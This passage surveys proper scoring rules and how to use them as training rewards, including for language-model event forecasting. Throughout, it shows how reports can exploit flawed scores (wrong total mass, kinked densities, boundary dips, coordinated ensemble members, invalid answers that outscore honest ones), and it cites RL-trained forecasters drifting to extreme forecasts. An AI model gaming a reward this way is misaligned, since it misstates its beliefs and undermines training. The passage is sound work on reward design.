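−(F(y) − G(y))² − G(y)(1 − G(y)),

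and integrating over y gives the expected loss ∫ (F − G)² in the table. Matheson and Winkler read the two parts as a reward for honesty and a reward for expertise, since the second part depends only on how spread out the forecaster's true beliefs are.

The CRPS has the same unit as the outcome. For a forecast that names a single value with certainty, it is minus the absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery give a closed formula for a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With μ = 20 degrees and σ = 3, the score is −0.70 if the temperature turns out to be 20 and −4.36 if it turns out to be 26. A forecast of 20 with certainty would score 0 and −6 in those two cases.

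The score does not require F to be a real cumulative distribution, because it penalizes each threshold separately. Suppose a forecaster says that the temperature will be at most 10 with probability 0.6 and at most 20 with probability 0.5, which is impossible. The penalty at each threshold is still smallest at the true probability, so she gains nothing by such a report. If a report has the wrong total mass, so that F levels off at m instead of 1, each high threshold adds (m − 1)² to the penalty, and the total over infinitely many thresholds is infinite. A program that integrates only over a limited range returns a finite penalty, but the honest report is still the best one.

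Rounded data cause no trouble for the CRPS either. In the whole-number example, the expected CRPS is −1.826 for the flat density, −1.820 for spikes of width 0.1 and −1.818 for spikes of width one millionth. The true distribution also has an expected score of −1.818, to three decimals, and no report can do better. The forecaster gains slightly from the spikes only because they are closer to the true distribution.

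The score can also be built from quantiles. Matheson and Winkler used the example of a newsboy deciding how many papers to order when an unsold paper and a missed sale cost him different amounts. For the 90% quantile, the penalty is 0.1d for a report that is d units too high and 0.9d for one that is d units too low, so the best report is the value that the forecaster expects to be high enough nine times in ten. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, note that twice the integral of these penalties over all quantile levels equals the integral of the Brier scores over all thresholds.

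Small changes to the quantile version can stop it from rewarding honest reports. Gneiting and Raftery show that if a report is scored by the average squared distance between its quantiles and the outcome, the forecaster does best to report her mean with complete certainty, whatever she believes about the spread. This score equals the squared error of the report's mean plus the report's variance, so any uncertainty she admits worsens her score. Statisticians were using the same quantity to choose between models, under the name "predictive model choice criterion".

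### Should a near miss count?

If a forecaster puts most of her probability at 19 and 21 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 20, she gets credit under the CRPS but may get almost none under the log score. Statisticians disagree about which is right. Gneiting and Raftery report that José Bernardo argued in 1979 that a scientist should be judged only by the probability given to a small interval around the true value. They also credit him with proving that, under some regularity conditions, the log score is the only proper score for densities that does this. Atmospheric scientists argued that a score should also depend on how far the rest of the probability lies from the true value.

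Du sides with Bernardo. For any forecast, the outcome that gets the best CRPS is the median, even if the forecast gave the median no chance. Du illustrates this with two forecasts that have the same two-humped shape but different centres. When the outcome lands in one of the second forecast's humps and in the empty middle of the first, the first gets the better CRPS, so its developer ends up hoping for an outcome that the forecast ruled out.

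This isn't a failure of propriety, since a forecaster who really expected two humps would still do best to report them. It shows up when no forecast is right, which is the usual situation in training. Du's pair of bell curves, one too wide and the other too narrow by the same factor, shows how much the choice of score can then matter. For a standard normal outcome and a factor of 2, the expected scores are:

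| Report | Expected log score | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Correct width | −1.42 | −0.564 |
| Twice too wide | −1.74 | −0.656 |
| Twice too narrow | −2.23 | −0.610 |

The CRPS reverses the log score's ranking and scores the narrow forecast higher. A developer who can't reach the correct width should know which error the reward penalises less. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, call the choice between locality and sensitivity to distance "ultimately subjective", which seems fair for grading forecasts. For training, the penalty for a large miss is a more practical consideration. Under a normal forecast, the log score falls with the square of the distance from the mean to the outcome, while the CRPS falls roughly in proportion to that distance.

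The question also has to fix the unit. Moving from metres to kilometres adds log 1000 = 6.9 to the log score of every density and divides every CRPS by 1,000, so a model that chose its own unit could raise either reward without knowing anything more about the quantity. Du points out that a smooth change of variable never changes how the log score ranks two forecasts, because it multiplies both densities at the outcome by the same factor, but it may change how the CRPS ranks them.

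### Two formulas that agree only at total mass 1

For decades the CRPS was awkward to compute, because few of the integrals had known solutions. Work published in 2004 and 2005 supplied a more convenient form:

CRPS = ½ E|X − X′| − E|X − x|,

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the report. A program can estimate it from simulated draws, and most software for ensembles uses some version of it.

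The two forms are equal because the distance between two numbers is the length of the set of thresholds that separate them. A threshold y separates X from X′ with probability 2F(y)(1 − F(y)), so half their expected distance is ∫ F(1 − F). The same threshold separates X from the outcome x with probability F(1 − H) + (1 − F)H, where H(y) = 1{y ≥ x}. Subtracting this probability from F(1 − F) leaves −(F − H)², and integrating over all thresholds gives the cumulative form.

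Both steps use 1 − F(y) for the mass above the threshold. If the report has total mass m, the mass above is m − F(y), and the distance formula becomes

∫ [−(F − H)² + (m − 1)(F − H)] dy.

The extra term is zero when m = 1. For other values of m, it exactly cancels the penalty at high thresholds, where F − H equals m − 1, and so removes the cumulative form's protection.

For example, suppose a report puts mass m/2 at each of 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0. The distance formula gives m²/4 − m/2.

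| Total mass m | Distance formula | Cumulative formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | minus infinity |
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | minus infinity |
| 4 | 2 | minus infinity |

The highest CRPS a legitimate report can get is 0, the score for naming the outcome with certainty. Under the distance formula, an empty report also scores 0, and a report with a mass of 4 scores higher. For this report, the legitimate mass gives the lowest score of any mass. The bonus grows with m², compared with log m for the log score, so the flaw is more serious.

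This problem could arise even when the forecaster is honest. Many simulation methods attach a weight to each draw, and code that puts the raw weights into the distance formula scores a report whose total mass is the sum of the weights. Dividing each weight by that sum first gives the correct score, provided the sum is positive and no weight is negative.

### Several quantities at once, and heavy tails

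Gneiting and Raftery generalized the distance formula into the energy score, which also works for vectors, such as wind speed in two directions:

ES = ½ E‖X − X′‖^β − E‖X − x‖^β, with β between 0 and 2.

The energy score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite average of ‖X‖^β. The CRPS is the case β = 1 in one dimension. At β = 2 the score reduces to minus the squared distance between the outcome and the reported mean. It is then still proper, but not strictly, because it depends only on the mean of the reported distribution.

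The energy score can handle tails that are too heavy for the CRPS if β is small enough. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, has no finite mean, but if X follows it, the mean of the square root of |X| is finite. An energy score with β = ½ therefore gives a forecaster who believes X is Cauchy a reason to report that belief honestly, while the CRPS does not.

Their more general theorem replaces the distance with any non-negative, continuous function g that is "negative definite", meaning that the sum of a_i a_j g(x_i, x_j) over all pairs is never positive if the weights a_i add up to zero. In the proof, the weights are the differences between two distributions, which add up to zero only if both distributions have the same total mass. The theorem therefore includes the condition that rules out the mass-4 report, but someone who copies only the formula could easily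 miss it.

Accurate tails are hard to reward even inside the domain of proper scoring rules. If a forecast combines 99.9% of an accurate forecast with 0.1% of one whose tail is far too heavy, its cumulative distribution differs from the accurate one by at most 0.001, and its expected loss in CRPS is one millionth of what the heavy-tailed forecast alone would lose. Yet far enough into the tail, the mixture may overstate the probability of an extreme outcome a thousandfold. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, describe earlier theorems showing that this problem is unavoidable. For every proper score, there are forecasts with different tail indices (a measure of how slowly the probability of extreme values falls) whose scores are arbitrarily close, and taking the maximum over several scores doesn't help.

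Their own method divides each of the k largest observations by the (k+1)th largest and scores these ratios against the tail that each model implies. As the sample grows and the cutoff moves further out, the model with the true tail index gets the best score. The method needs a large sample of outcomes from the same distribution, such as an insurer's file of injury claims, so it can't be used to reward a single forecast.

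### Ensembles

Weather services usually forecast with an ensemble, a set of M simulated futures called members. Anyone scoring an ensemble must decide whether to grade the particular M numbers its members produced or the process that generated them.

The ordinary ensemble CRPS grades the numbers. It treats them as a distribution with probability 1/M on each:

−(1/M) Σ |x_j − y| + (1/(2M²)) ΣΣ |x_j − x_k|,

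where y is the observation. Now suppose that the members are independent draws from a model's distribution. Of the M² pairs in the double sum, M pair a member with itself and contribute zero. The average credit for spread is therefore too small by a factor of (M − 1)/M, and a model that maximizes this score learns to spread its members too little.

The "fair" version removes the bias by dividing by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M². Its expected value is the CRPS of the distribution that the members are drawn from, so a model gets the best expected score by drawing them from the true distribution.

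The difference is large for small ensembles, which are the only ones practical for developers to use in training. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, trained a weather model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with four members at low resolution and two at high resolution. If the truth follows a standard normal distribution and the members are independent draws from a normal distribution with the correct mean, the expected score is highest at the following standard deviations (the correct value is 1).

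| Members | Ordinary | Almost fair | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.998 | 1 |

With two members, the ordinary score would teach a model to show barely more than a third of the real uncertainty.

The "almost fair" column shows a score that Lang and colleagues devised because the fair score has a defect. If every member but one equals the observation, the last member can take any value without changing the score. Suppose the temperature is 15 degrees and three of four members predict 15. The fair score is 0 whether the fourth predicts 15 or 400. Exact ties are rare in theory, but machine learning models often run in 16-bit arithmetic or lower, where nearby values round to the same number.

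The flat region is larger than this case. If the lowest member of any ensemble is already below the observation, moving it down by another d raises its distance to the observation, which adds d/M to the penalty. The move also raises its distance to each of the other M − 1 members, and the fair formula subtracts exactly d/M in total for this. The same holds for moving the highest member up once it is above the observation. On any single occasion, then, the fair score doesn't penalize an outer member for being too far out, whatever the distance.

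The almost fair score is a weighted average of the fair score, with weight α, and the ordinary score, with weight 1 − α. Lang and colleagues used α = 0.95. A stray member now lowers the score, by 1.2 in the example with a fourth member at 400 degrees. But the almost fair score has a slight bias toward too little spread, about 5% with two members in the normal example. Lang and colleagues also rewrote the sum so that every term is non-negative when the score is used as a loss, because subtracting large, nearly equal numbers is risky at low precision.

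The resulting model has 229 million parameters and uses random noise to generate different possible forecasts. The high-resolution version trained for about seven days on 128 GPUs. In forecasts for the coming days, the model outperformed the centre's physics-based ensemble on most variables and lead times. An earlier version, trained on squared error, lost small-scale detail at longer lead times because that loss favours blurred forecasts. Members of the new ensemble kept realistic detail throughout. This is good evidence that a proper score works as a training signal at scale, at least when the network's design lets it do little besides forecast.

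One part of that design matters more than it may seem. Each member gets its own independent noise, so no member can adjust to what the others say. The fair score needs this independence. With two members, it is

−½ (|x_1 − y| + |x_2 − y| − |x_1 − x_2|),

which is 0 whenever the observation falls between them. A forecaster who writes both numbers herself can answer "minus a million and plus a million" and get a perfect score every day, while honest independent draws from a standard normal distribution average −0.56. With more members, the best coordinated answer puts the lowest and highest numbers at the very ends of the distribution and the others at evenly spaced quantiles in between.

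A language model that writes a list of ten possible values in a single answer is like this forecaster, because each value can depend on the ones before it. The ordinary score is the right one for such a list. The best ten values under that score are the 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to the 95% quantiles, which are a sensible summary of the model's probability distribution. If the ten values come instead from separate runs, with no run given the output of another, the fair score is the right one, and the ordinary score would train the model to be overconfident.

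When the draws are numerous and independent, the choice hardly matters. Krüger and colleagues prove that, under minimal assumptions, the CRPS computed from a growing number of simulated draws approaches that of the underlying distribution. The log score needs stricter conditions because the draws must first be turned into a density. Krüger and colleagues recommend skipping that step where possible. Many statistical models first draw parameters and then draw the outcome from a known density with those parameters. For these models, averaging the known densities works better than smoothing the simulated outcomes.

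## Scores that ignore the normalising constant, 2005 to 2012

Both repairs of the log score, subtracting the total mass and dividing by it, require the scorer to know the total mass. For a density over many variables, that total is an integral that is often impossible to compute. In *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, Hyvärinen (2005) proposed a way to fit densities without the integral, and this method turned out to be a proper scoring rule.

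### Why the total mass is hard to compute

Many statistical models start from a positive function that gives only relative densities. In a model of photographs, for example, the function may show that one small patch is three times as likely as another without giving a density for either. Dividing the function by its integral over all possible patches, called the normalising constant, turns it into a density.

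For a single quantity, a computer can approximate the integral by adding up values on a grid. But a grid with ten points per dimension has 10^n points in n dimensions. Hyvärinen worked with patches of 8 by 8 pixels, which have 63 dimensions once the average brightness is removed, so the grid would have 10^63 points. He considered numerical integration practically impossible for almost any model with more than two dimensions. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, list Markov networks and multi-layer networks among the models with this problem.

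The log score fails if the normalising constant is left out. Hyvärinen shows this with a bell curve that lacks its constant, exp(−M(x − μ)²/2), where a larger M means a narrower curve. The logarithm of this function is highest when M = 0, so the best-scoring report equals 1 everywhere and has infinite total mass. Before 2005, statisticians mostly estimated the constant by slow simulation or used approximations that could be poor.

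### Matching slopes

The normalising constant is the same for every x, so dividing by it shifts the log density up or down without changing its slope. Here ψ(x) is the slope of the reported log density at x, and φ(x) is the slope of the true one. For a normal report with mean μ and standard deviation σ, ψ(x) is −(x − μ)/σ².

Hyvärinen proposed choosing the report that minimises the average of ½(ψ − φ)². Statisticians have long called such a slope the "score", a usage that has nothing to do with scoring forecasts, so he named the method score matching. It seems to require the true slope φ, which nobody knows, but integration by parts removes φ from the calculation. What remains is the Hyvärinen score, here as a reward:

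−ψ′(x) − ½ψ(x)².

The Hyvärinen score, written as a reward, is minus the second derivative of log p at the outcome, minus half the square of the first derivative. The first term is highest where the log density curves sharply downwards, and the second is highest where it has zero slope. The reward is therefore highest when the outcome falls at the top of a sharp peak.

For a normal report with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the Hyvärinen score at outcome x is 1/σ² − (x − μ)²/(2σ⁴). If the truth is a standard normal, the honest report averages 0.5. A report with the correct mean averages 0.22 if its standard deviation is twice the true value, and −4 if it is half the true value. The Hyvärinen score penalises overconfidence much more than the log score does, since the losses from these two errors are 0.28 and 4.5, compared with 0.32 and 0.81 under the log score.

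### The proof and its conditions

Let q be the true density and p the report. The expected reward is −∫qψ′ − ½∫qψ². Integration by parts replaces −∫qψ′ with ∫q′ψ, minus the change in qψ from one end of the range to the other. Since q′ = qφ, and if qψ vanishes at both ends, completing the square gives

expected reward = ½∫qφ² − ½∫q(ψ − φ)².

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is best when ψ = φ. The proof uses these conditions:

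1. *Smoothness.* The slope ψ must have a derivative everywhere, and q must be differentiable. Otherwise the integration by parts can fail.
2. *Vanishing boundary term.* The product qψ must go to zero at both ends of the range.
3. *Finite averages.* The averages of ψ² and φ² under the true distribution must be finite.
4. *Positivity.* If the slopes agree along an unbroken range, the log densities differ by a constant, and that constant is zero if both densities have total mass 1. If q is zero somewhere, the range may break into pieces with a different constant on each.

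Positivity matters only for strict propriety. The other conditions are needed to show that honesty is optimal at all.

Authors use these conditions to define different classes of densities. Waghmare and Ziegel, like Pic and colleagues, require two continuous derivatives and a slope of log p that goes to zero far from the centre. Their class contains the Cauchy distribution, which the CRPS cannot handle because the distribution has no mean. An honest Cauchy report has an expected Hyvärinen score of 0.25, and no other report in the class does as well. Read literally, the definition excludes the normal distribution, because the slope of its log p grows without limit.

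Ehm and Gneiting (2012), in *Local proper scoring rules of order two*, chose a class that contains normal and logistic densities and their finite mixtures, but excludes the Cauchy because its tails are too heavy. Restricting densities to either class is sufficient for propriety but not necessary. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules*, found no natural choice of class and warned that the union of two classes can violate the boundary condition even when each class satisfies it.

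Multiplying p by any constant leaves ψ and ψ′ unchanged, so a program that reports twice the correct density, with total mass 2, scores the same as one that reports the correct density. Like the spherical score, the Hyvärinen score is strictly proper only up to a constant factor. Even a flat function with infinite mass gains no advantage, because it scores 0 for every outcome, less than the 0.5 that an honest forecaster expects for a standard normal.

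Choosing the unit would still be a way to cheat, because switching from metres to kilometres multiplies both terms of the score by a million. Each term involves two derivatives.

Hyvärinen first tested score matching on a four-dimensional model with a known normalising constant, so that he could compare it with maximum likelihood, which uses the log score. Both methods' errors shrank as the sample grew from 500 to 16,000, but score matching's were slightly larger. When the data came from a somewhat different distribution than the model assumed, score matching did slightly better. He then fitted 200 filters to the image patches, using a model with no known constant, and found 200 distinct filters instead of copies of a few.

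### The whole family of local scores

If a local score can use only the density's value at the outcome, the log score is the only proper one. Parry and colleagues showed that if the score can also use the density's derivatives there, other proper scores exist whose highest derivative is the second, the fourth or any other even one, but never an odd one. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) summarises their result as showing that every proper local score on an interval combines the log score with a score that doesn't need the normalising constant.

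Ehm and Gneiting characterised the scores that stop at the second derivative. Their construction resembles Savage's tangent picture. Take any convex function f of the slope and pay

f(ψ) − ψf′(ψ) − ψ′f″(ψ).

After integration by parts, the expected reward is the average, under q, of

f(ψ) + (φ − ψ)f′(ψ).

This is the height at φ of the tangent to f at ψ. It is never above f(φ), so its average is at most the average of f(φ), which the honest report achieves. Taking f(ψ) = ½ψ² gives the Hyvärinen score.

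Ehm and Gneiting also propose f(ψ) = log cosh ψ, which grows only linearly when ψ is large. For a standard normal report, both the Hyvärinen score and the log cosh score are 1 at an outcome of 0. At an outcome of 6, the Hyvärinen score is −17, while the log cosh score is −0.69 and hardly falls further for more distant outcomes.

They compared the scores on 23,691 two-day temperature forecasts for the Pacific Northwest in spring 2000. Two methods of correcting a five-member ensemble performed almost equally well, with the same one slightly ahead on all five scores. The uncorrected ensemble, turned into a normal curve with the same mean and variance, did far worse. Its average Hyvärinen score was about −5,700, on the scale used above, and its log cosh score was −0.23, while both corrected forecasts scored about 0.06 on each. When the ensemble members nearly agree, σ is small, and the Hyvärinen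 penalty for a miss grows with 1/σ⁴. A few such days can dominate the average, so the log cosh score would probably work better for training.

Discrete outcomes have no slopes, but a score can use ratios of probabilities, which also cancel the normalising constant. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) develops the theory for outcomes that have designated neighbours. One such score is the pseudo-likelihood, which the statistician Julian Besag introduced in the 1970s. Suppose a picture consists of 20 pixels, each black or white. For each pixel, the scorer computes the probability that the report gives to its actual colour, given the colours of the other 19, and adds the logarithms of these probabilities. Each probability depends only on the ratio between the picture's probability and that of the same picture with that pixel flipped. The scorer therefore needs only 20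 ratios, whereas the normalising constant is a sum over all 1,048,576 possible pictures.

### Kinks

Smoothness is the easiest condition to violate. Suppose the true distribution is standard normal, and a forecaster adds a row of tiny arches to its log density. Along each arch, the added slope falls from +1 to −1 at a rate of 100 per unit of x, then jumps back to +1 where the next arch begins. Each arch is 0.02 wide and 0.005 high, so a plot of the density would look almost the same. The change worsens the expected log score by about 0.000001.

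Between the jumps, ψ′ is −101 instead of −1, so the first term of the Hyvärinen score is 101. The second term averages about −0.67, so the expected reward rises from 0.5 to about 100.

The formula leaves out the corners where the arches meet. The slope jumps up by 2 at each corner, and there are 50 corners per unit of x, so including them would subtract 100 and leave an expected reward of 0.33, below the 0.5 for an honest report. But a continuous outcome almost never lands exactly on a corner, and the derivatives are ordinary everywhere else. Hyvärinen's theorem excludes this report by requiring a differentiable slope. Without that requirement, the reward has no upper limit. For example, arches with a rate of 10,000 are only 0.00005 high but give a reward of about 10,000.

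A kink in the density can also lower an honest report's score. The Laplace density falls exponentially on both sides of a sharp peak, so its logarithm has a slope of +1 or −1 everywhere except at the peak. An honest report therefore scores −0.5 for practically every outcome, while a Laplace report ten times too wide scores higher, at −0.005. The peak should have added +1 to the honest report's average, but the formula leaves it out.

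Requiring smooth reports restores the theorem but may not protect a training run. Suppose the forecaster rounds off each corner over a width of one millionth. The report is now smooth, and its expected reward is again about 0.33. But only about one outcome in 20,000 lands in a rounded corner, where the reward is about minus two million. The reward for the other outcomes still averages about 100. If a model trains on a few thousand outcomes, probably none of them will land in a rounded corner and incur the penalty.

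A scorer can do better by accepting only densities that are smooth by construction and can't bend too sharply. Finite mixtures of normal curves qualify if she sets a minimum width for each curve. A network that outputs a log density should use smooth activation functions. If it uses piecewise linear ones, the log density is also piecewise linear, so ψ′ is zero almost everywhere and the reward reduces to −½ψ², which favours a flat report.

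The minimum width also matters for rounded data. In the earlier example with eleven equally likely whole numbers, the Hyvärinen score is 0 for a flat density, 100 for spikes of width 0.1, and a trillion for spikes of width one millionth. Making the spikes ten times narrower multiplies the Hyvärinen score by 100 but adds only 2.30 to the log score.

### Edges

Many quantities, such as waiting times and incomes, can't be negative. Suppose a waiting time follows an exponential distribution with rate 1, whose density is e^(−x) for positive x. If a forecaster reports rate r, her log density has constant slope −r, so her score is −r²/2 however long the wait turns out to be. The honest report, r = 1, scores −0.5, and lower rates always score better, so she gains by reporting a flatter distribution than the true one.

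Parry and colleagues use this example to show what happens when the boundary condition fails. The true density is 1 at x = 0, so qψ isn't zero there. Integration by parts therefore leaves an extra −r in the expected reward, which penalises a steep report at the edge.

The same term can also increase the reward. A forecaster can report the true density with a slight dip at zero, where the log density is 0.01 too low but recovers within the first thousandth of a unit. If the recovery is exponential at a rate of 10,000, the slope of the log density at zero is +99 instead of −1, and the expected reward is also about 99. The reported density is smooth and positive for every x above zero, and it is almost identical to the true density.

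When the range of outcomes has two edges, the error can favour overconfidence. If the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the honest report is a flat density, which scores 0. A bell curve centred on ½ and cut off at 0 and 1 can score 6 on average.

The repair is to multiply the squared difference in slopes by a weight w(x) that goes to zero at the edge. Integration by parts then gives the reward

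−(wψ)′ − ½wψ²,

and the boundary term is wqψ. For positive quantities, Parry and colleagues obtain w = x² by applying the ordinary Hyvärinen score to the logarithm of x. A report of rate r now earns 2rx − ½r²x², which averages 2r − r² when the true rate is 1. The best report is r = 1, as it should be. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the weight x(1 − x) makes the flat report optimal again in the example above.

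Until recently, statisticians chose a weight for each kind of region, then checked that it removed the boundary term. Shetty, Mahajan and Seelamantula (2026), in *Generalised Score Matching on Convex Domains*, derive the weight instead. They start from a method that compares the reported density at each observed point with the density at other points in a neighbourhood around it, then shrink the neighbourhoods towards zero. The size and shape of the neighbourhoods determine the weight.

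One way to choose the neighbourhoods is to take a convex function on the region and use the inverse of its second derivative as the weight. For positive quantities, −log x has second derivative 1/x², which gives the weight x² again. In several dimensions, the weight is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives.

Shetty and colleagues tested two such weights on a normal distribution cut off at the faces of a polytope and on a distribution over sets of proportions that sum to 1. With 800 observations, one of the two had the lowest median error of all the methods in at least 42 of 50 settings. They also proved that the resulting score is strictly proper for densities that satisfy their boundary conditions. A positive weight isn't enough, because the boundary term also depends on the true density and the report.

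### Separate humps

The fourth condition, positivity, fails in an example that Ehm and Gneiting adapt from the statistician Peter Huber. The density has one hump to the left of zero and its mirror image to the right, and is exactly zero in between. A forecaster gives probability α to the right hump and 1 − α to the left one. Changing α multiplies each hump by a constant, which leaves the slope of the log density unchanged, so a forecaster who gives the right hump a 1% chance gets the same score as one who gives it 50%, whatever the outcome.

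The problem remains in practice when the density between the humps is very small rather than zero. Suppose the truth is an equal mixture of two normal curves with standard deviation 1, centred at −5 and +5. A forecaster who reports the right curves with weights of 90% and 10% loses 0.51 under the log score but only about 0.000008 under the Hyvärinen score. The slope of the reported log density differs noticeably from the true slope only near zero, where outcomes almost never fall. If the centres are at −2 and +2, the loss under the Hyvärinen score is about 0.10.

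Forecasters can't exploit this failure the way they can exploit kinks and edges, because the honest report still scores best or ties for best. But a model trained on this reward gets almost no signal about how much weight to put on each hump, and these weights may be the most important part of the forecast. If one hump represents a mild winter and the other a harsh one, the weights give the probability of a harsh winter.

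Adding a multiple of the log score would restore the signal and keep the score proper, but would also bring back the normalising constant. Noise-contrastive estimation estimates the constant along with the model's other parameters by training the model to tell real data from artificial noise. *Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) compared the method with score matching and other methods in simulations and found that it gave the best trade-off between computing time and accuracy.

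Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, use a form of score matching that avoids some of these problems. During training, a program adds random noise of known strength to real images, and a network learns to predict the clean image from the noisy one. Subtracting the noisy image from the best prediction and dividing by the variance of the noise gives exactly the slope of the log density of noisy images. The network can therefore learn the slope by minimising squared error, without a second derivative, so adding kinks doesn't improve its score. The noise also fills the gaps between humps. With noise of standard deviation 5, the two curves at −5 and +5 widen until they merge into a single hump, and their weights affect the slope where outcomes are common. The network learns the slopes at many noise levels, and the generator starts from pure noise and uses them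 to reach a clean image as the noise level falls. Waghmare and Ziegel credit score matching as the basis of the techniques behind many recent advances in machine learning.

### One construction for many scores

Nagai and Yano (2026), in *A unified approach for estimation of unnormalized models via Stein operators*, bring score matching, pseudo-likelihood and noise-contrastive estimation into one framework. They apply a linear operation L, such as taking the derivative, to the reported density p and divide the result by p. Multiplying p by a constant multiplies Lp by the same constant, so the ratio usually stays the same. A concave function of this ratio then yields a proper score, stated as a loss. The score is strictly proper if the function is strictly concave and no two densities in the model have the same ratio.

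Nagai and Yano generalise the conditions from Hyvärinen's proof. They require that moving L from one factor of an integrand to the other leaves no extra term. For derivatives, this means integration by parts with no jumps and no boundary term. The requirement that no two densities share a ratio excludes densities whose humps are separated by a zero.

Scores that ignore the normalising constant are closely related to Stein operators, which turn a test function into one whose average under a given distribution is zero. For a smooth density whose logarithm has slope ψ, and with no boundary term, the average of g′ + ψg is zero for every suitable function g. Setting g = ψ shows that ψ′ + ψ² should average zero over draws from the reported distribution. For a standard normal, this quantity is x² − 1, which does average zero.

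A scorer could use this identity to check a report before rewarding it. The report with arches averages about −100, and an exponential report of rate r always gives r². The check would usually catch the rounded arches too, since a few thousand draws from the report would probably miss the corners, just as the outcomes do. The check requires draws from the report, which may take a slow simulation if the normalising constant is unknown. A report with the wrong weights on two separate humps would pass, because its density is smooth.

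## Event forecasts written as text, 2024 to 2026

Every score described so far requires the report to be a valid probability distribution. When a language model predicts the next token, the network's last layer, the softmax, guarantees this by exponentiating the raw outputs and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) relied on this guarantee to train language models with the Brier and spherical scores instead of the log score. Neither score is local, so scoring a whole text would require the probability of every possible text. They instead scored one token at a time, since a program can easily sum over a vocabulary. In training from scratch, the log score still gave the best results and the Brier score the worst, perhaps because the training settings came from earlier work with the log score.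 But switching to another score for the last stage of training often helped. On LLaMA-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, the Brier score raised a standard measure of English-to-German translation quality from 25.4 to 29.2. In a smaller translation model, the same switch improved the Brier score but significantly worsened the log score. Two strictly proper scores have the same optimum, but until a model reaches it, improving one score can worsen the other.

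### Reading a probability out of text

A model that reasons about a news event before forecasting it may write several paragraphs and end with a number such as 0.7. The softmax still determines the probability of each token, but it doesn't ensure that the tokens spell a single valid probability. The model can write 1.4, two different numbers, or no number. A program called a parser looks for a probability in the text, and the developer has to decide what reward to give the model if there isn't one.

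A readable number can still be ambiguous about its scale. The prompt in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) specifies a number from 0 to 100, so an output of 0.9 is a forecast of 0.9%, even if the model used a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.9 is 90%.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. Each prompt contained a question and news headlines from before a chosen date. The reward was the Brier score for a single event. Under what they called the "strict" version, an answer without a probability between 0 and 1 received −1, the same as a forecast that was certain and wrong. They used a "soft" version to evaluate the finished models, which gave such answers −0.25, the score for a forecast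 of 50%.

They tested the models on 1,265 later questions, with the following results. (The papers in this section report Brier scores as losses; here higher is better, as elsewhere.)

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The 14B model before training | −0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training, seven forecasts combined | −0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | −0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | −0.151 | 0.043 |

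The calibration error is the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, averaged over ten groups of forecasts. The small trained model beat o1, then a leading reasoning model, but did much worse than the market.

Some training runs produced extreme forecasts. With standard GRPO and no further safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Extreme forecasts can be right, since some questions have nearly certain answers, but the model also wrote 0.000 for an event whose probability it had described in its reasoning as "almost zero". The Brier score does little to discourage this. If an event has a 1% chance, forecasting 0 instead of 1% worsens the expected score by only 0.0001.

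When Turtel and colleagues removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or became gibberish. They then added penalties for gibberish, stray passages in other languages and missing explanations, and trained on about 100,000 more questions generated by a program. After these changes, the share was 13.1%. Because they changed the data and the reward together, it's hard to say how much the penalties contributed to the increase.

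### What an invalid answer should earn

A calibrated forecaster who gives an event probability q expects a Brier score of −q(1 − q), which is lowest at q = ½, where it equals −0.25. The expected log score is also lowest at q = ½, where it is −ln 2, or about −0.69. If an invalid answer receives a fixed score c above the minimum for the scoring rule in use, the forecaster expects to score better with an invalid answer when q is close enough to ½. Under the Brier score with c = −0.20, this happens when q is between about 0.28 and 0.72. With c = 0, it happens on every question that isn't certain.

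Turtel and colleagues write that, under their safeguards, any formatting error "zeroes the reward". If the reward runs from −1 to 0, zero is the best reward available, so the rule is a penalty only if the programmer first shifts the other rewards upwards. Using zero as a penalty with such a reward is an easy mistake to make, because in many training set-ups rewards run from 0 to 1 and zero means failure.

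Setting c to exactly −0.25 removes the incentive for a calibrated forecaster, but a model at the start of training is rarely calibrated. If it says p and the event happens with frequency q, its expected Brier score is −(p − q)² − q(1 − q). Since 0.25 − q(1 − q) equals (q − ½)², opting out at −0.25 pays whenever

|p − q| > |q − ½|,

that is, whenever the model's forecast is further from the truth than 50% is. Suppose events to which the model gives 90% happen 60% of the time. Its forecasts average −0.33, so an invalid answer earns 0.08 more on average, and GRPO makes invalid answers more common. Once every answer in a group is invalid, the learning signal disappears.

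Some real models average a log score below −ln 2 (about −0.693) before they are trained to forecast. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, before this training. It averaged −0.721 on 293 questions from Metaculus and −0.717 on 500 questions generated from news, so it would have scored higher by refusing every question if each refusal scored −ln 2. After training on 5,120 questions with a log-score reward, it averaged −0.574 and −0.598, respectively. Levy scored forecasts against Polymarket prices instead of outcomes, and the untrained models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, averaged between −1.66 and −0.98.

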